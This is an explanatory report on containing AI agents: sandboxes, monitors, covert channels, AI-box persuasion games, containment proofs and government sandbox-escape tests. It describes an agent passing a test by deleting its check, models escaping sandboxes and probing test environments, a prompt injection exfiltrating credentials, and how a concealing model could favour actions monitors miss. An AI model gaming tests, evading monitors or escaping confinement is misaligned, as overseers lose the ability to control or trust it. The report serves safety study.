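# Isolation and deployment safeguards for advanced reasoning models

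## What do isolation and deployment safeguards mean for a reasoning model?

Isolation and deployment safeguards are the two main kinds of protection that developers put around an advanced AI model when they test or release it. Isolation limits what the model can reach, and something outside the model enforces the limit whatever the model tries to do. Examples include a restricted computing environment and an air gap, which means having no network connection to the outside world. Deployment safeguards apply while the model is in use. They include monitors (systems that review what a model does and can raise an alert or stop it), classifiers (smaller models or detectors that label text or actions as allowed or suspect), permission checks, instructions, and rules about who gets access. The question of how far developers can rely on each approach became pressing in 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic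 and Google disclosed that models under test had got into other organisations' computer systems. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), which compares the three sets of incidents, concludes that the model alone is not the safety boundary.

### From a reasoning model to an agent

A language model takes in text and produces more text. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in a long written series of steps, called the chain of thought, before it answers or acts. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) attribute large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science to this training and to the extra computing power such models use on each question. They illustrate the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until someone grinds it and sits dry until it drowns.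 A model without reasoning answers that it is a sugar cube, then interprets each line to fit that answer. A reasoning model works through the lines, considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and chooses coffee.

Even a reasoning model only produces text on its own. A harness turns it into an agent. The harness is the software that gives the model instructions and tools and carries out its tool calls (Bengio and colleagues call this scaffolding). When the model writes a request, such as to run a command, the harness runs the command and returns the result. The model reads the result and writes its next request, and the cycle repeats until the model finishes or something stops it.

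Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. A test is a small program that checks whether other code gives the right answer. The agent runs the test, reads the error message, opens the files that look responsible, changes a line and runs the test again. It may repeat these steps dozens of times with nobody watching.

A chatbot can also do harm, but usually only after a person reads its answer and decides to act on it. An agent's output takes effect as soon as the harness executes it. What it can affect depends on what the harness connects to. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents as inheriting the connectivity of the systems in which they act. The same model can therefore be nearly harmless in one product and dangerous in another. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) quotes Hegelich and colleagues on this point, saying that the question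 worth asking "shifts from which model to which system". Anthropic's engineering account *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes two products that differ in this way. In the chat service claude.ai, the company's model, Claude, runs code in a temporary environment on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's files. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, runs on the user's machine and can work with its files, command line and network, because a coding agent is of limited use without them.

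### What each approach limits

A common way to isolate an agent is to run its code in a sandbox. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) explains that in systems security, the word means an environment that restricts an untrusted program's permissions and access to resources. The paper also warns that AI researchers use the word for simulators, digital replicas of machines and supervised trials, which need not confine anything. This section uses the security sense. Such a sandbox restricts what a program can do, regardless of its reasons for doing it. Anthropic gives the example of credentials, the passwords and keys that open other systems. If they never enter the sandbox, no user, attacker or model that has found a "creative" path to its goal can extract them from it.

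Deployment safeguards act on a model's behaviour. Some, such as the standing instructions in a harness, change what the model tends to do, as training does earlier. Others intervene when the model acts. For example, a classifier blocks a suspect command, or a monitor halts the trajectory, which is the whole sequence of reasoning, actions and results on one task. Anthropic writes that because models are probabilistic, all such defences shape what an agent tends to do, but not what it is theoretically capable of doing. They have a miss rate, which is the share of harmful actions they fail to stop.

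A sandbox can block harmless actions and allow unwanted ones, as the failing test shows. Suppose the agent works in a sandbox that lets it edit the project folder and run commands there, with the network switched off. This is roughly the default for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and OpenAI applies the limits to any command the agent starts as well as to its own file edits. An ordinary repair goes through without interruption. If the repair needs a software package from the internet, the sandbox blocks the download, although it is probably harmless. If a file in the project contains planted instructions to send the user's passwords to a stranger, the sandbox blocks that too, provided the agent can't read the passwords. But if the agent gets the test to pass by deleting the check inside it, the sandbox doesn't stop it, because the agent is allowed to edit files in that folder.

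If safeguards replace the sandbox, the package downloads and the agent finishes sooner. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning and edits may notice the deleted check, which file access restrictions could not have distinguished from honest work. Whether the passwords are stolen also becomes a matter of chance, since the model may refuse the planted instructions, a classifier may flag the transfer, or both may fail.

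A fixed rule can also limit what an agent does with the resources it can reach. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) describes a gym reservation agent whose permissions determined which service it could call but not whose reservation it could act on. CoSAI distinguishes sandboxing, which controls whether an agent can reach a resource, from authority, which controls what the agent may do once it has reached it. In this report, a limit on authority counts as isolation when software outside the model enforces it without exception, and as a deployment safeguard when it is an instruction the model is supposed to follow.

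### Permission checks and other mixed cases

Many of the controls developers ship do not fit neatly under either definition. OpenAI describes Codex's controls as two layers: a sandbox mode, which sets what the agent can technically do, and an approval policy, which sets when it must ask before acting. Approval can override the sandbox, so if the agent asks to download a package and gets permission, the command runs outside it.

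At first, the user decided whether an agent could leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that OpenAI released in April 2026, in which a separate agent reviews each request to leave. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

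In this arrangement, the sandbox is isolation and the decision to open it is a deployment safeguard, so only the reviewer's judgement guarded against harm from the 713 approved actions. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect such a system to give deterministic guarantees. They also do not offer it as protection against a model that hides its intentions, because that model could word a harmful request so that it looks benign, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer never looks.

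One reasonable way to classify a mixed case is by whether any part of the system can grant an exception. Anthropic reports that in Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides command by command whether to enforce it, and a persuasive planted prompt or a tired user can get that process to let something out. The first version of Claude Cowork, the company's agent for general office work, had no component that could make an exception. Of the two, only the Cowork design is isolation in the strict sense. Safeguards can also protect isolation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that after the incidents of summer 2026, the company built a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, blocks the action and alerts a human.

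### Three sources of harm

Anthropic's May 2026 account sorts the security risks of agents into three categories by where the harm starts. In user misuse, a person directs the agent to do something harmful, out of malice or carelessness. In model misbehaviour, the agent takes a harmful action that no one asked for. This category includes misalignment, a model's pursuit of something its developer or user did not intend. The third category is outside attackers, who work through the tools, files and network connections that the agent uses. They typically use prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the agent reads or passing them to it through a deceived user.

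Isolation helps against all three, because it does not depend on working out which of them is happening, but it has gaps. A user who wants instructions for making a weapon needs only a written answer, and no sandbox prevents the model from writing one. Anthropic notes that a compromised Claude could still ruin the files in the folder it has been given to work on, which is inside the boundary. On a user's own computer, the user often sets the boundary. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of Codex users within OpenAI had written standing exceptions so broad that any command beginning with "python", a common programming language, could run outside the sandbox.

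Deployment safeguards cover the written answer, which a classifier can inspect before it reaches the user. They also address misbehaviour through training and monitoring, although Anthropic is cautious about the trend in misbehaviour. Its more capable models make fewer mistakes than their predecessors, but they are also better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

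Safeguards have a mixed record against outside attackers, and those at the model level are almost by design unable to catch a malicious instruction that the user passes on unknowingly. During an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to send the employee's credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. This result shows how reliably that one prompt worked, not how often such attacks succeed in general, but the reason for the failure applies more widely. Anthropic's model-level defences judge actions against the user's intent, and here the user gave the instruction, so a classifier had nothing anomalous to detect. The company concluded that only the environment could have stopped the attack, through limits on which files the agent can read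 and through egress control, which is enforced outside the agent and restricts which outside addresses its environment may contact.

### Likelihood and blast radius

Anthropic divides the risk of an agent into two components, how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. The usual way to combine them is to multiply. It helps to split the likelihood further, into the rate *a* at which the agent attempts harmful actions and the miss rate *m* of whatever is watching it:

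risk = *a* × *m* × *D*

where *D* is the damage that an uncaught action does. The most that *D* could be, given the access the agent has, is its blast radius. Training and instructions lower *a*, monitors and classifiers lower *m*, and isolation lowers *D*.

A hypothetical example shows why the last factor gets so much attention. Suppose that an agent attempts something harmful once in 10,000 actions and that its monitor misses 17 per cent of these attempts. (Anthropic reports a similar miss rate for the classifier that approves commands in Claude Code, though that rate is for overeager actions, which are not all harmful.) A company whose agents take a million actions a day would see about 17 uncaught harmful actions daily. The company may accept this if each action can at worst spoil a folder that has a backup, but the same safeguards are plainly inadequate if any one of the actions could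 shut down a hospital's systems.

The formula is crude because it treats the misses as random. A model that concealed its aims would favour the actions that a monitor is most likely to miss, and perhaps those that do the most damage. Each approach also affects more than one factor. A sandbox can have a flaw, which gives isolation its own likelihood of failure, and a monitor that halts a trajectory halfway reduces the damage.

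Anthropic says better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood of failure, but the blast radius grows with every increase in capability and access. By May 2026 the company routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier, and its developers were more productive as a result. Refusing access means forgoing such gains, which grow as agents become able to do the work of a person or a team. Still, in April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release one model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it judged the blast radius too high.

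### Two claims

The first of the two disputed claims is that only isolation can be relied on. *Containment Verification* (2026) makes the clearest case for it, proposing a mathematically checked layer of software between a model and the world. The paper argues that whether the layer works depends on ordinary deterministic code, so it does not become less reliable as the model becomes more capable. If the layer offers no way to express a forbidden action, a more capable model cannot express it either, even if it has completely planned the exploit. This guarantee holds only if the running software matches the checked specification, the specification has no gaps, and the model can affect the world only through that layer. It does not cover truthfulness, deception or persuasion.

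*If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) describes how the makers of Azure SRE Agent, a Microsoft product, reached a similar position through practice. They found that human review improved safety but limited what the agent could do alone, while permanent credentials preserved its autonomy but raised the risk. They moved control out of the model and into the software around it.

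The second claim is that safeguards applied during use can make a connected model safe enough. Most commercial releases of agents rely on this claim, though few people state it so directly. It starts from a real weakness of sandboxing, which, as Bengio and colleagues note, limits harm by limiting what the system can directly accomplish. Trębacz and colleagues say that developers should aim for agents that people can trust with the same permissions as employees, but concede that this was not yet the case in April 2026. The comparison is apt because firms give employees access that they could use to do great damage, and rely on character, supervision and the prospect of getting caught to prevent it. Most of the case for the second claim depends on showing that something comparable holds for models.

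In practice, nearly everyone combines the two. Under the company rule described in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, Codex works in a bounded environment where everyday actions proceed freely and riskier ones stop for review. Official guidance is similar. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists least privilege (giving an agent no more access than its task requires) alongside runtime assurance, interruptibility and human oversight. People still disagree about which layer must hold when the others fail. The cryptographer Green (2026) addressed this question in September in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, as a self-described referee between other people's arguments. Earlier that month, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that security practitioners mostly blame the year's incidents on missing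 precautions, while AI safety researchers mostly blame a failure to give models the right aims. Kapoor and Narayanan side with the security practitioners on what went wrong at OpenAI, and think further investment in controlling agents will achieve more than further investment in aligning them, but they deny that control is a solved problem.

Anthropic now relies on isolation in some settings and on deployment safeguards in others. In August 2026 it admitted that its cybersecurity tests had largely depended on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, when they needed several. It now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to default to a hardened sandbox with no internet access. Customers who use its safeguarded models are exempt.

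## Can a capable AI be confined in principle?

The advice to test models in a hardened sandbox assumes that some sandbox could hold them. Computer scientists took up the general question long before language models existed. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. Operating systems could already stop the program from reading anything the customer had not handed over, but Lampson worried that it might secretly pass the data it did receive to the program's owner. Unlike wrong answers, which the customer can inspect, such a leak usually leaves no trace.

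Lampson used the term "confinement problem" for the task of preventing a program from leaking information. A solution had to work for any program, including one written to defeat it. A solution could cause the program to stop working, as long as it prevented leaks.

### Channels nobody intended

Lampson listed every leak he could think of and sorted them into three kinds. A program can write to storage that an outsider later reads. It can misuse a legitimate channel, such as the bill for its services, by encoding a little of the customer's data in the amount. Or it can use a covert channel, which nobody designed to carry information. In Lampson's example, a program varies how hard it computes, which makes everything else on the machine run slower or faster, and another program reads those changes as ones and zeros. The signal may be faint and noisy, but Lampson pointed out that suitable coding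 gets the message through reliably as long as there is any effect at all.

Forbidding the program to call any other program would confine it. Lampson thought this quite impractical, since even ordinary input and output involve the operating system. For legitimate and covert channels he proposed masking, in which the customer determines everything that goes into the channel. If the seller publishes its prices, for example, the customer can work out the bill, and the program cannot influence the amount. The operating system can do something similar for machine load by slowing the program down or adding meaningless activity. Where that takes too many resources, it can limit the rate of the leak and the customer can accept the leakage that remains.

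Lampson did not expect anyone to find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Lipner concluded in 1975 that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seemed to carry an unreasonable performance penalty.

How much a covert channel matters depends on its speed, on how long it stays open and on the size of the secret. The *Covert Channel Analysis Guideline*, a US guide from 1993 for builders of high-security computers, gives a simple way to estimate the speed. Sending one bit takes the time to set the signal, plus the time to read it, plus two switches between the sending and receiving programs. For one channel in Secure Xenix, an operating system of the period, these came to 3.05, 12.1 and 6 milliseconds:

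1,000 ÷ (3.05 + 12.1 + 6) ≈ 47 bits per second

Far slower channels can still be dangerous. The guide gives the example of a 64-bit encryption key that stays valid for an eight-hour session. A channel carrying one bit every ten seconds would leak the key in under 11 minutes. The guide recommends a limit of 0.002 bits per second for this case, so that the session ends before the whole key gets out. For an archive of up to 10,000 satellite images, by contrast, a channel of 10,000 bits per second would leak less than 0.2 per cent of the archive in an hour, and the guide treats the threat as negligible.

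The same arithmetic applies to an agent that runs for a month. The last column uses one terabyte, a plausible size for a large model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model).

| Channel speed (bits per second) | Time to leak a 64-bit key | Total leaked in 30 days | Time to leak one terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 8.9 hours | 648 bytes | 127 million years |
| 0.1 | 10.7 minutes | 32 kilobytes | 2.5 million years |
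| 1 | 64 seconds | 324 kilobytes | 250,000 years |
| 10,000 | under 0.01 seconds | 3.2 gigabytes | 25 years |

A channel that leaks a tenth of a bit per second can send more than 5,000 words of plain English in a month. That is too slow to extract a model's weights in practice, but fast enough to leak a password. US criteria at the time accepted channels slower than 0.1 bits per second and recommended that builders reduce faster ones to 1 bit per second where possible. According to the guide, no specific policy justified either figure.

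Some defences reduced performance less than Lipner's conclusion might suggest. On one VAX computer, randomising the relation between real time and the time available to programs reduced performance by 5 to 6 per cent. But such measures work against channels that someone has already identified.

### The AI-box experiments

The owner of Lampson's program was its accomplice, waiting outside for the data. A confined AI may have no accomplice, but someone normally reads its output, and that person might become one. Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, made this argument in 2002 against a proposal to keep an AI in sealed hardware with a single text channel to its programmers. He claimed that an AI much more intelligent than people could persuade its keeper to release it, however good the hardware, because "humans are not secure".

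Yudkowsky's opponents replied that they could always say no. He offered to test this in a role-play, with himself as the AI and the doubter as the gatekeeper. The two talked in a private chat channel for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper had not released the AI by the end, Yudkowsky would pay $10 in the first game, in March 2002, and $20 in the second, that July.

He then wrote a protocol for later games. The person playing the AI may lie, but may not use real-world rewards or threats to persuade the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including plain refusal or dropping out of character, but has to keep talking. The AI wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily decides to release it, so accepting a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape does not count. Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree.

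Yudkowsky eventually ran five games, and another player, Justin Corwin, ran 26. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *AI Boxing*, both got out in some games but not all. Corwin sought out his opponents and set no time limit, whereas Yudkowsky's had come to him. The AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, notes that the transcripts of Yudkowsky's games have never been public.

Yudkowsky deliberately kept the exchanges secret. He reasoned that anyone who read a winning argument would insist it would not have worked on them, and that people could not reassure themselves this way without knowing what happened. On a mailing list in July 2002, Michael Wiik called the exercise ridiculous and asked what it could prove if the person playing the AI might lie. Yudkowsky answered that the gatekeeper has the final say on whether a move breaks the protocol and must also be the one to announce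 the release.

That answer deals with cheating by the AI player, and it makes the reported outcomes fairly credible. If the reports are honest, even one release refutes the claim that text alone could never change the mind of someone who has firmly decided to keep the AI in. Without the transcripts, though, nobody can tell whether the winning arguments would work outside a game, where releasing the AI has real consequences, or use them to train better gatekeepers. The results also don't give a success rate for the wider population, because Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine being persuaded. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

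The protocol also lets one person release the AI alone, which makes the box weaker than it has to be. An organisation could require several people to agree, a variant Yudkowsky listed for others to try. But the protocol makes the box look too secure in another way, because a real AI would not need a formal release if its keeper were willing to build something from its blueprint.

### Oracles and their readers

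One way to limit the danger from what an AI can do is to build an Oracle AI, which Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) define in *Thinking inside the box* as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. They examine various ways of controlling such a system and conclude that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges.

The AI Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)* lists measures from that paper and from Yampolskiy's 2012 paper on leakproofing the singularity. They include physically isolating the AI with no control over machinery, limiting what passes between it and people, running it in a virtual world where it would reveal any hostile intentions before it reached the real one, and periodically resetting its memory. In 1973, Lampson similarly required a confined program to keep nothing between calls, so that it could not collect data and hand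 it over later.

Masking, however, does not work for an oracle. A bill can be masked because the customer can calculate the correct amount without the program's help. People consult an oracle because they cannot work out the answer themselves, so they cannot determine in advance what it should output. An AI whose output is used therefore has a channel to the world through the people who read that output and act on it, and cutting that channel makes the AI useless.

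*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) describes a compromise from Yampolskiy's 2012 paper, which is to restrict the AI to yes-or-no answers, so that each answer carries at most one bit. A hundred questions a day would come to about 0.001 bits per second, below the limit the 1993 guide set for protecting an encryption key. An AI confined this way would struggle to win over its keeper or smuggle out a program.

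The number of bits an AI can output is a better measure of how much secret information it could leak than of how much harm its advice could do. If a hospital asks whether a drug is safe and acts on the answer, one false "yes" can kill people. The harm depends on the decision based on the answer, so limiting the AI to short answers doesn't reduce it. Whoever relies on the answer needs another way to check it. For a mathematical proof, a simple program can do this line by line.

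Another proposal aims to remove the oracle's incentive to steer its readers by having it choose each answer as if it expected nobody to read it. This safeguard depends on what the system will try to do, so it is closer to training than to isolation.

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy examined the trade-offs between containment mechanisms in 2016. Alfonseca and colleagues cite their paper when discussing how to balance security against usability, and note that the most secure method could make the AI useless. Yampolskiy had gone further in an earlier paper, suggesting that nobody should let an AI out of the box under any circumstances. By 2020, *On Controllability of AI* reported a general consensus among researchers that confinement is impossible to maintain. That may describe opinion in the field at the time, but it is not an argument that confinement is impossible. The one attempted mathematical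 proof that the survey discusses is narrower than its title suggests.

### The undecidability proof

Alfonseca and colleagues derive their result from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will finish or run for ever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can do this for every program and input. If one existed, someone could write a program that takes a piece of code, uses the procedure to predict whether that code would halt when fed a copy of itself, and then does the opposite. Given its own code, this program would halt if the procedure predicted that it would run for ever, and vice versa. The prediction would be wrong in both cases, so no such procedure can exist.

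The paper shows that a perfect test for harm would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose that a procedure Harm(*R*, *D*) exists. It always finishes, and it correctly reports whether running program *R* on input *D* will harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Build a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then, if that run ever ends, carries out a fixed harmful action.
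3. If *T* halts, HaltHarm goes on to the harmful action. If *T* runs for ever, HaltHarm never gets that far. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when *T* halts.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The verdict reveals whether *T* halts on *I*.
5. This works for every *T* and *I*, so Harm would solve the halting problem. No such procedure can exist.

Suppose *T* checks the even numbers above 2 one by one and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. To determine whether the corresponding HaltHarm is dangerous, the test would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unresolved since 1742. It would also have to settle every other question that can be put in this form.

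The paper applies the theorem to AI by assuming that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program and that its language includes at least one operation that harms people. It defines a machine as containable if some control strategy stops the machine from acting when there is reason to predict harm, and "allows it otherwise". Since no procedure can make that prediction correctly in every case, the paper concludes that the containment problem is incomputable.

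### What the proof leaves open

The most direct reply was *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. It points out that the core of the argument goes back to Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, and that it rules out a procedure that works for every program, whereas engineers only need to know about the particular program they are working on. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Likewise, mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER adds that developers could in principle build an AI that does not execute arbitrary programs as subroutines, in which case the first assumption fails.

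The general point is right, but the suggested remedy is less reassuring for the agents of 2026. A coding agent writes and runs programs, which comes close to the assumption behind the halting-problem argument. A trained model is also nothing like the transparent code that CSER recommends, and CSER itself accepts that complex programs can be unpredictable in practice. A better answer to the argument is that real runs are finite. If the harness stops every program after an hour, whether a program reaches a given instruction in that time is decidable, because someone can run it in isolation for an hour to find out. Predicting what the instruction would then do to people remains extremely difficult, but not because of the halting problem.

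The proof's second limit matters more for isolation. The proof defines containment as stopping every harmful run while permitting every harmless one, and it rules out only a control strategy that does both. A box does not have to permit every harmless run. A computer that never starts the program prevents all the harm the program could do, without predicting anything. Less drastically, a sandbox with no network connection blocks both harmless downloads and data theft without having to tell them apart.

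Alfonseca and colleagues come close to acknowledging this. In the 2021 version, they suppose that people can perfectly contain the AI while experts test it, and then ask whether the experts could verify that it is safe to release. So the result bears less on containment than on the decision to release the AI. It also applies to any monitor meant to recognise every harmful action, which would have to solve the problem that the theorem shows to be unsolvable. The proof is therefore a stronger argument against relying on safeguards alone than against isolation.

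The proof isn't a devastating argument against safeguards either. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) circulated it under the same title five years before publication, with an abstract claiming that containment is impossible in principle. The published abstract limits this claim to "total containment", and the published paper adds a passage after the proof conceding that approximate solutions may be possible, with an error rate that is arbitrarily small but never zero. Those errors need not include harmful programs judged safe, since a checker that rejects everything it cannot prove safe makes only false alarms. The Max Planck Society included little of this in its public announcement, headlined *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*.

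### Proving properties of the layer around the model

The paper that presents the proof rejects formal verification, the use of mathematics to prove that software behaves as specified, as a way to contain a superintelligence. It argues that the method works only for highly restricted classes of programs, and a superintelligence would not belong to one. *Containment Verification* avoids this objection by verifying the layer that carries out the AI's requests, which people can keep small, instead of the AI itself.

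The method starts with a fixed list of the kinds of action that the AI can request, such as reading a file or calling a tool. For the proof, the AI is a procedure with no content that may return any action on the list at any time. Nothing in the proof depends on the AI's training or aims, so it covers the worst choices that any model could make. The guarantee has this form:

for every sequence of actions *a*₀, *a*₁, *a*₂, … and every step *i*, the policy Π(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *e*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ₊₁) holds

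Here *s*ᵢ is the state of the layer before the step, *a*ᵢ is the action the AI requests, *e*ᵢ is the effect the layer allows, and *s*ᵢ₊₁ is the state afterwards. The policy Π is a condition such as "any file read lies inside the project folder". If the AI requests a file outside the folder, the layer produces an event with no effect, so the condition still holds.

The proof has two parts. The first shows that a simplified version of the layer obeys the policy whatever the AI requests. The second shows that the detailed version starts in a state that matches the simplified version, and that each of its steps matches a step permitted in the simplified version. By induction, the detailed version also always obeys the policy. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, verifies both parts and compiles the checked code into Python.

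The paper applies the method to PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building agents. Its interface allows four kinds of action. The policy restricts reads to the workspace and calls to approved tools, and it limits the number of steps. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs for two example agents in four runs. The Dafny verifier accepted all the final proofs, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the program.

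These runs showed that a specification can pass every check and still leave the effect it was meant to govern unmonitored. The second agent used information that the standard policy template had no place for. When the model writing the specification could see the agent's code, it detected the mismatch and left the corresponding field blank. The safety condition then applied to nothing, so it was trivially true. A proof establishes that the layer obeys the written policy, but someone still has to check that the policy covers the danger.

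The guarantee also assumes that the agent cannot bypass the layer, a condition the paper calls effect exclusivity. The theorem does not cover faults in the operating system or hardware, so the paper recommends putting a conventional sandbox beneath the layer. It also does not cover timing and side channels, the modern name for many of the leaks that Lampson called covert. The proof can rule out forbidden messages sent through the interface, but not signals the agent sends by varying the load on the machine.

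The proof's formal model also leaves out the person who reads the agent's messages. A policy can restrict an agent to sending messages to one approved address, but the proof doesn't cover whether a message will persuade the recipient to do something the agent cannot. Proofs about the layer that enforces the policy therefore don't answer the AI-box argument, which concerns this kind of persuasion.

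Within its limits, this is a counterexample to the idea that a more capable AI must eventually defeat any box. But the guarantee is strong only when the interface is narrow. If the AI may run any command, the guarantee covers only whatever limits apply to commands. The paper leaves frameworks with dozens of action types to future work, and a coding agent's command line is wider than those because it accepts almost any program. Alfonseca and colleagues had objected that an AI built to help with epidemics or climate change could not work under the restrictions that verification needs. That objection still applies to the interface, even if it no longer applies to the AI.

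## How are models isolated in practice, and how strong is the isolation?

Because most coding agents can run any command, their developers rely on more general barriers than a mathematically checked layer. The strength of such a barrier depends largely on what the agent still shares with the host, the machine it runs on. *A field guide to sandboxes for AI* (Willison, 2026) summarises a guide by Luis Cardoso that sorts sandboxes mostly by how they use the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel controls memory, files and network connections, so a program has to send it a request, known as a system call, to open a file. A program that triggers a kernel flaw through a system call may be able to take over the whole machine.

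### From process sandboxes to air gaps

The lightest barrier is an operating-system process sandbox. The agent's programs run directly on the host, but the kernel blocks some of their requests, such as writing outside one folder. macOS has a built-in tool called Seatbelt for this, and Linux has several, including bubblewrap and seccomp. The programs start at once and can use whatever is installed on the machine. They also share its kernel and often many of its files, so the user has to trust the entire kernel and whoever wrote the rules. gVisor is a stronger sandbox, and its developers point out that such rules reduce what a program can attack, but the program can still make requests to the same kernel that enforces them.

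A container gives a group of programs its own files, process list and network settings, so that from inside it looks like a separate computer. Docker is the best-known tool for making containers. The programs still run on the host's kernel. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five sandbox products and found that the container-based one reported the host's exact kernel version. Users of that product have to trust the host's kernel, the container software and the settings. The study counted about 3,500 published Linux kernel vulnerabilities in the two years to May 2026, compared with 11 in all five sandbox engines combined. A container exposes any of those kernel flaws that an ordinary program can trigger, though not all of them can be triggered that way.

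gVisor puts a second kernel in between. An ordinary program called the Sentry intercepts the agent's system calls and handles most of them itself. gVisor's *Security Model* gives the purpose as additional defence against untrusted code that exploits kernel bugs. The Sentry still needs the host's kernel for some tasks, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that its filter allowed only 84 system calls. The container product in their study allowed all 400 or more, because it switches off Docker's default filter. gVisor's users therefore have to trust the Sentry and a much smaller part of the host's kernel. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* describes a two-layer sandbox, because a program that defeats the Sentry still faces Linux's own restrictions. The price is compatibility, since software that needs a feature the Sentry lacks will fail.

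A virtual machine (VM) has its own complete kernel. A hypervisor, which is software on the host, works with the processor to present the VM with what looks like a separate computer. An agent that takes over the VM's kernel still has to get through the hypervisor. A microVM is a VM with very few virtual devices, so it starts quickly and gives an attacker less to attack. A microVM shares the processor with the host, and its users have to trust the hypervisor and the parts of the host's kernel that the hypervisor uses, which can be small. While running the same data-processing job, the container product in the study used 62 different system calls on the host, gVisor used 41, and the three microVM products used between 8 and 25.

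Docker now runs agents in microVMs. A coding agent often needs to build containers, which requires its own copy of Docker's control software, and Docker concedes that a container sharing the host's kernel can't safely isolate that software. According to developer guidance in the University of Cambridge's *docker sandboxes for agentic ai*, the agent gets the project folder, a private copy of Docker and limited network access, but can't reach the host's processes, its other files or any secrets the user has not passed in.

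A full VM has the same kind of boundary as a microVM but usually more virtual hardware, such as a display. Each virtual device is code that handles requests from inside the VM and may have flaws, so a full VM is not necessarily stronger. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, September 2026) relays a tester's finding that an off-the-shelf VM did not contain a cyber-capable model. A reader's comment below the post quotes another result, in which the agent crashed a machine running Firecracker, a security-focused microVM, but did not escape, though the tester thought it might have with more time. These runs are too few to rank the two technologies, but they are consistent with extra devices weakening isolation.

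With every barrier described so far, whoever controls the host also controls the sandbox. With hardware-backed separation, the processor keeps the memory of a confidential VM private even from the host's kernel and hypervisor. Intel, AMD and Arm each have a version. The confidential VM still shares the processor with the host, and the host decides when the VM runs. Its users have to trust the chip, the firmware (the low-level software that comes with the chip) and whatever runs inside the VM.

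An air gap is the strongest form of isolation. A sandbox with its network switched off is weaker because it depends on software to keep the network off. An air gap still requires trustworthy people and drives to carry data in and out. The persuasion problem from the AI-box experiments also remains, because somebody reads the results. An air gap also makes the system much less useful. A model running on its developer's servers can't drive an agent behind an air gap, because the agent has to contact the model at every step. The model would have to run inside the air gap too.

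### A government test of containers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how often models escape from containers. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes 18 tasks, each with a known type of weakness added on purpose. The researchers placed every container inside a VM, so that an escape would do no damage, and told the model to get out. Each model had five attempts at each task.

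Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, succeeded in 49 per cent of attempts in the paper's main results and 56 per cent in a later update. No model in the original group solved any task in the two hardest categories. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, a summary from March 2026, estimated that the hardest tasks would take an experienced professional one to two hours. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, then solved every task at least once. The improvement was partly due to a higher limit on tokens (the units of text that a model processes), as the later models could use up to 100 million per attempt, 40 times the original limit. Even so, the test had stopped distinguishing the best models within about two months of publication.

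Marchand and colleagues planted the weaknesses, asked the models to escape and had nobody watching for it, so these figures are not the odds that a model will escape from a well-maintained sandbox. All of Mythos Preview's 14 failed attempts ended with the sandbox no longer responding, which in real use would attract attention and stop the agent. The test does establish that a frontier model has a good chance of finding a known weakness if there is one, and many attempts cost only about a dollar each. The easier tasks involved mistakes in settings, which AISI considers likely in developers' tools and hastily built prototypes. During development, models also found four ways out that the test's designers had left by accident.

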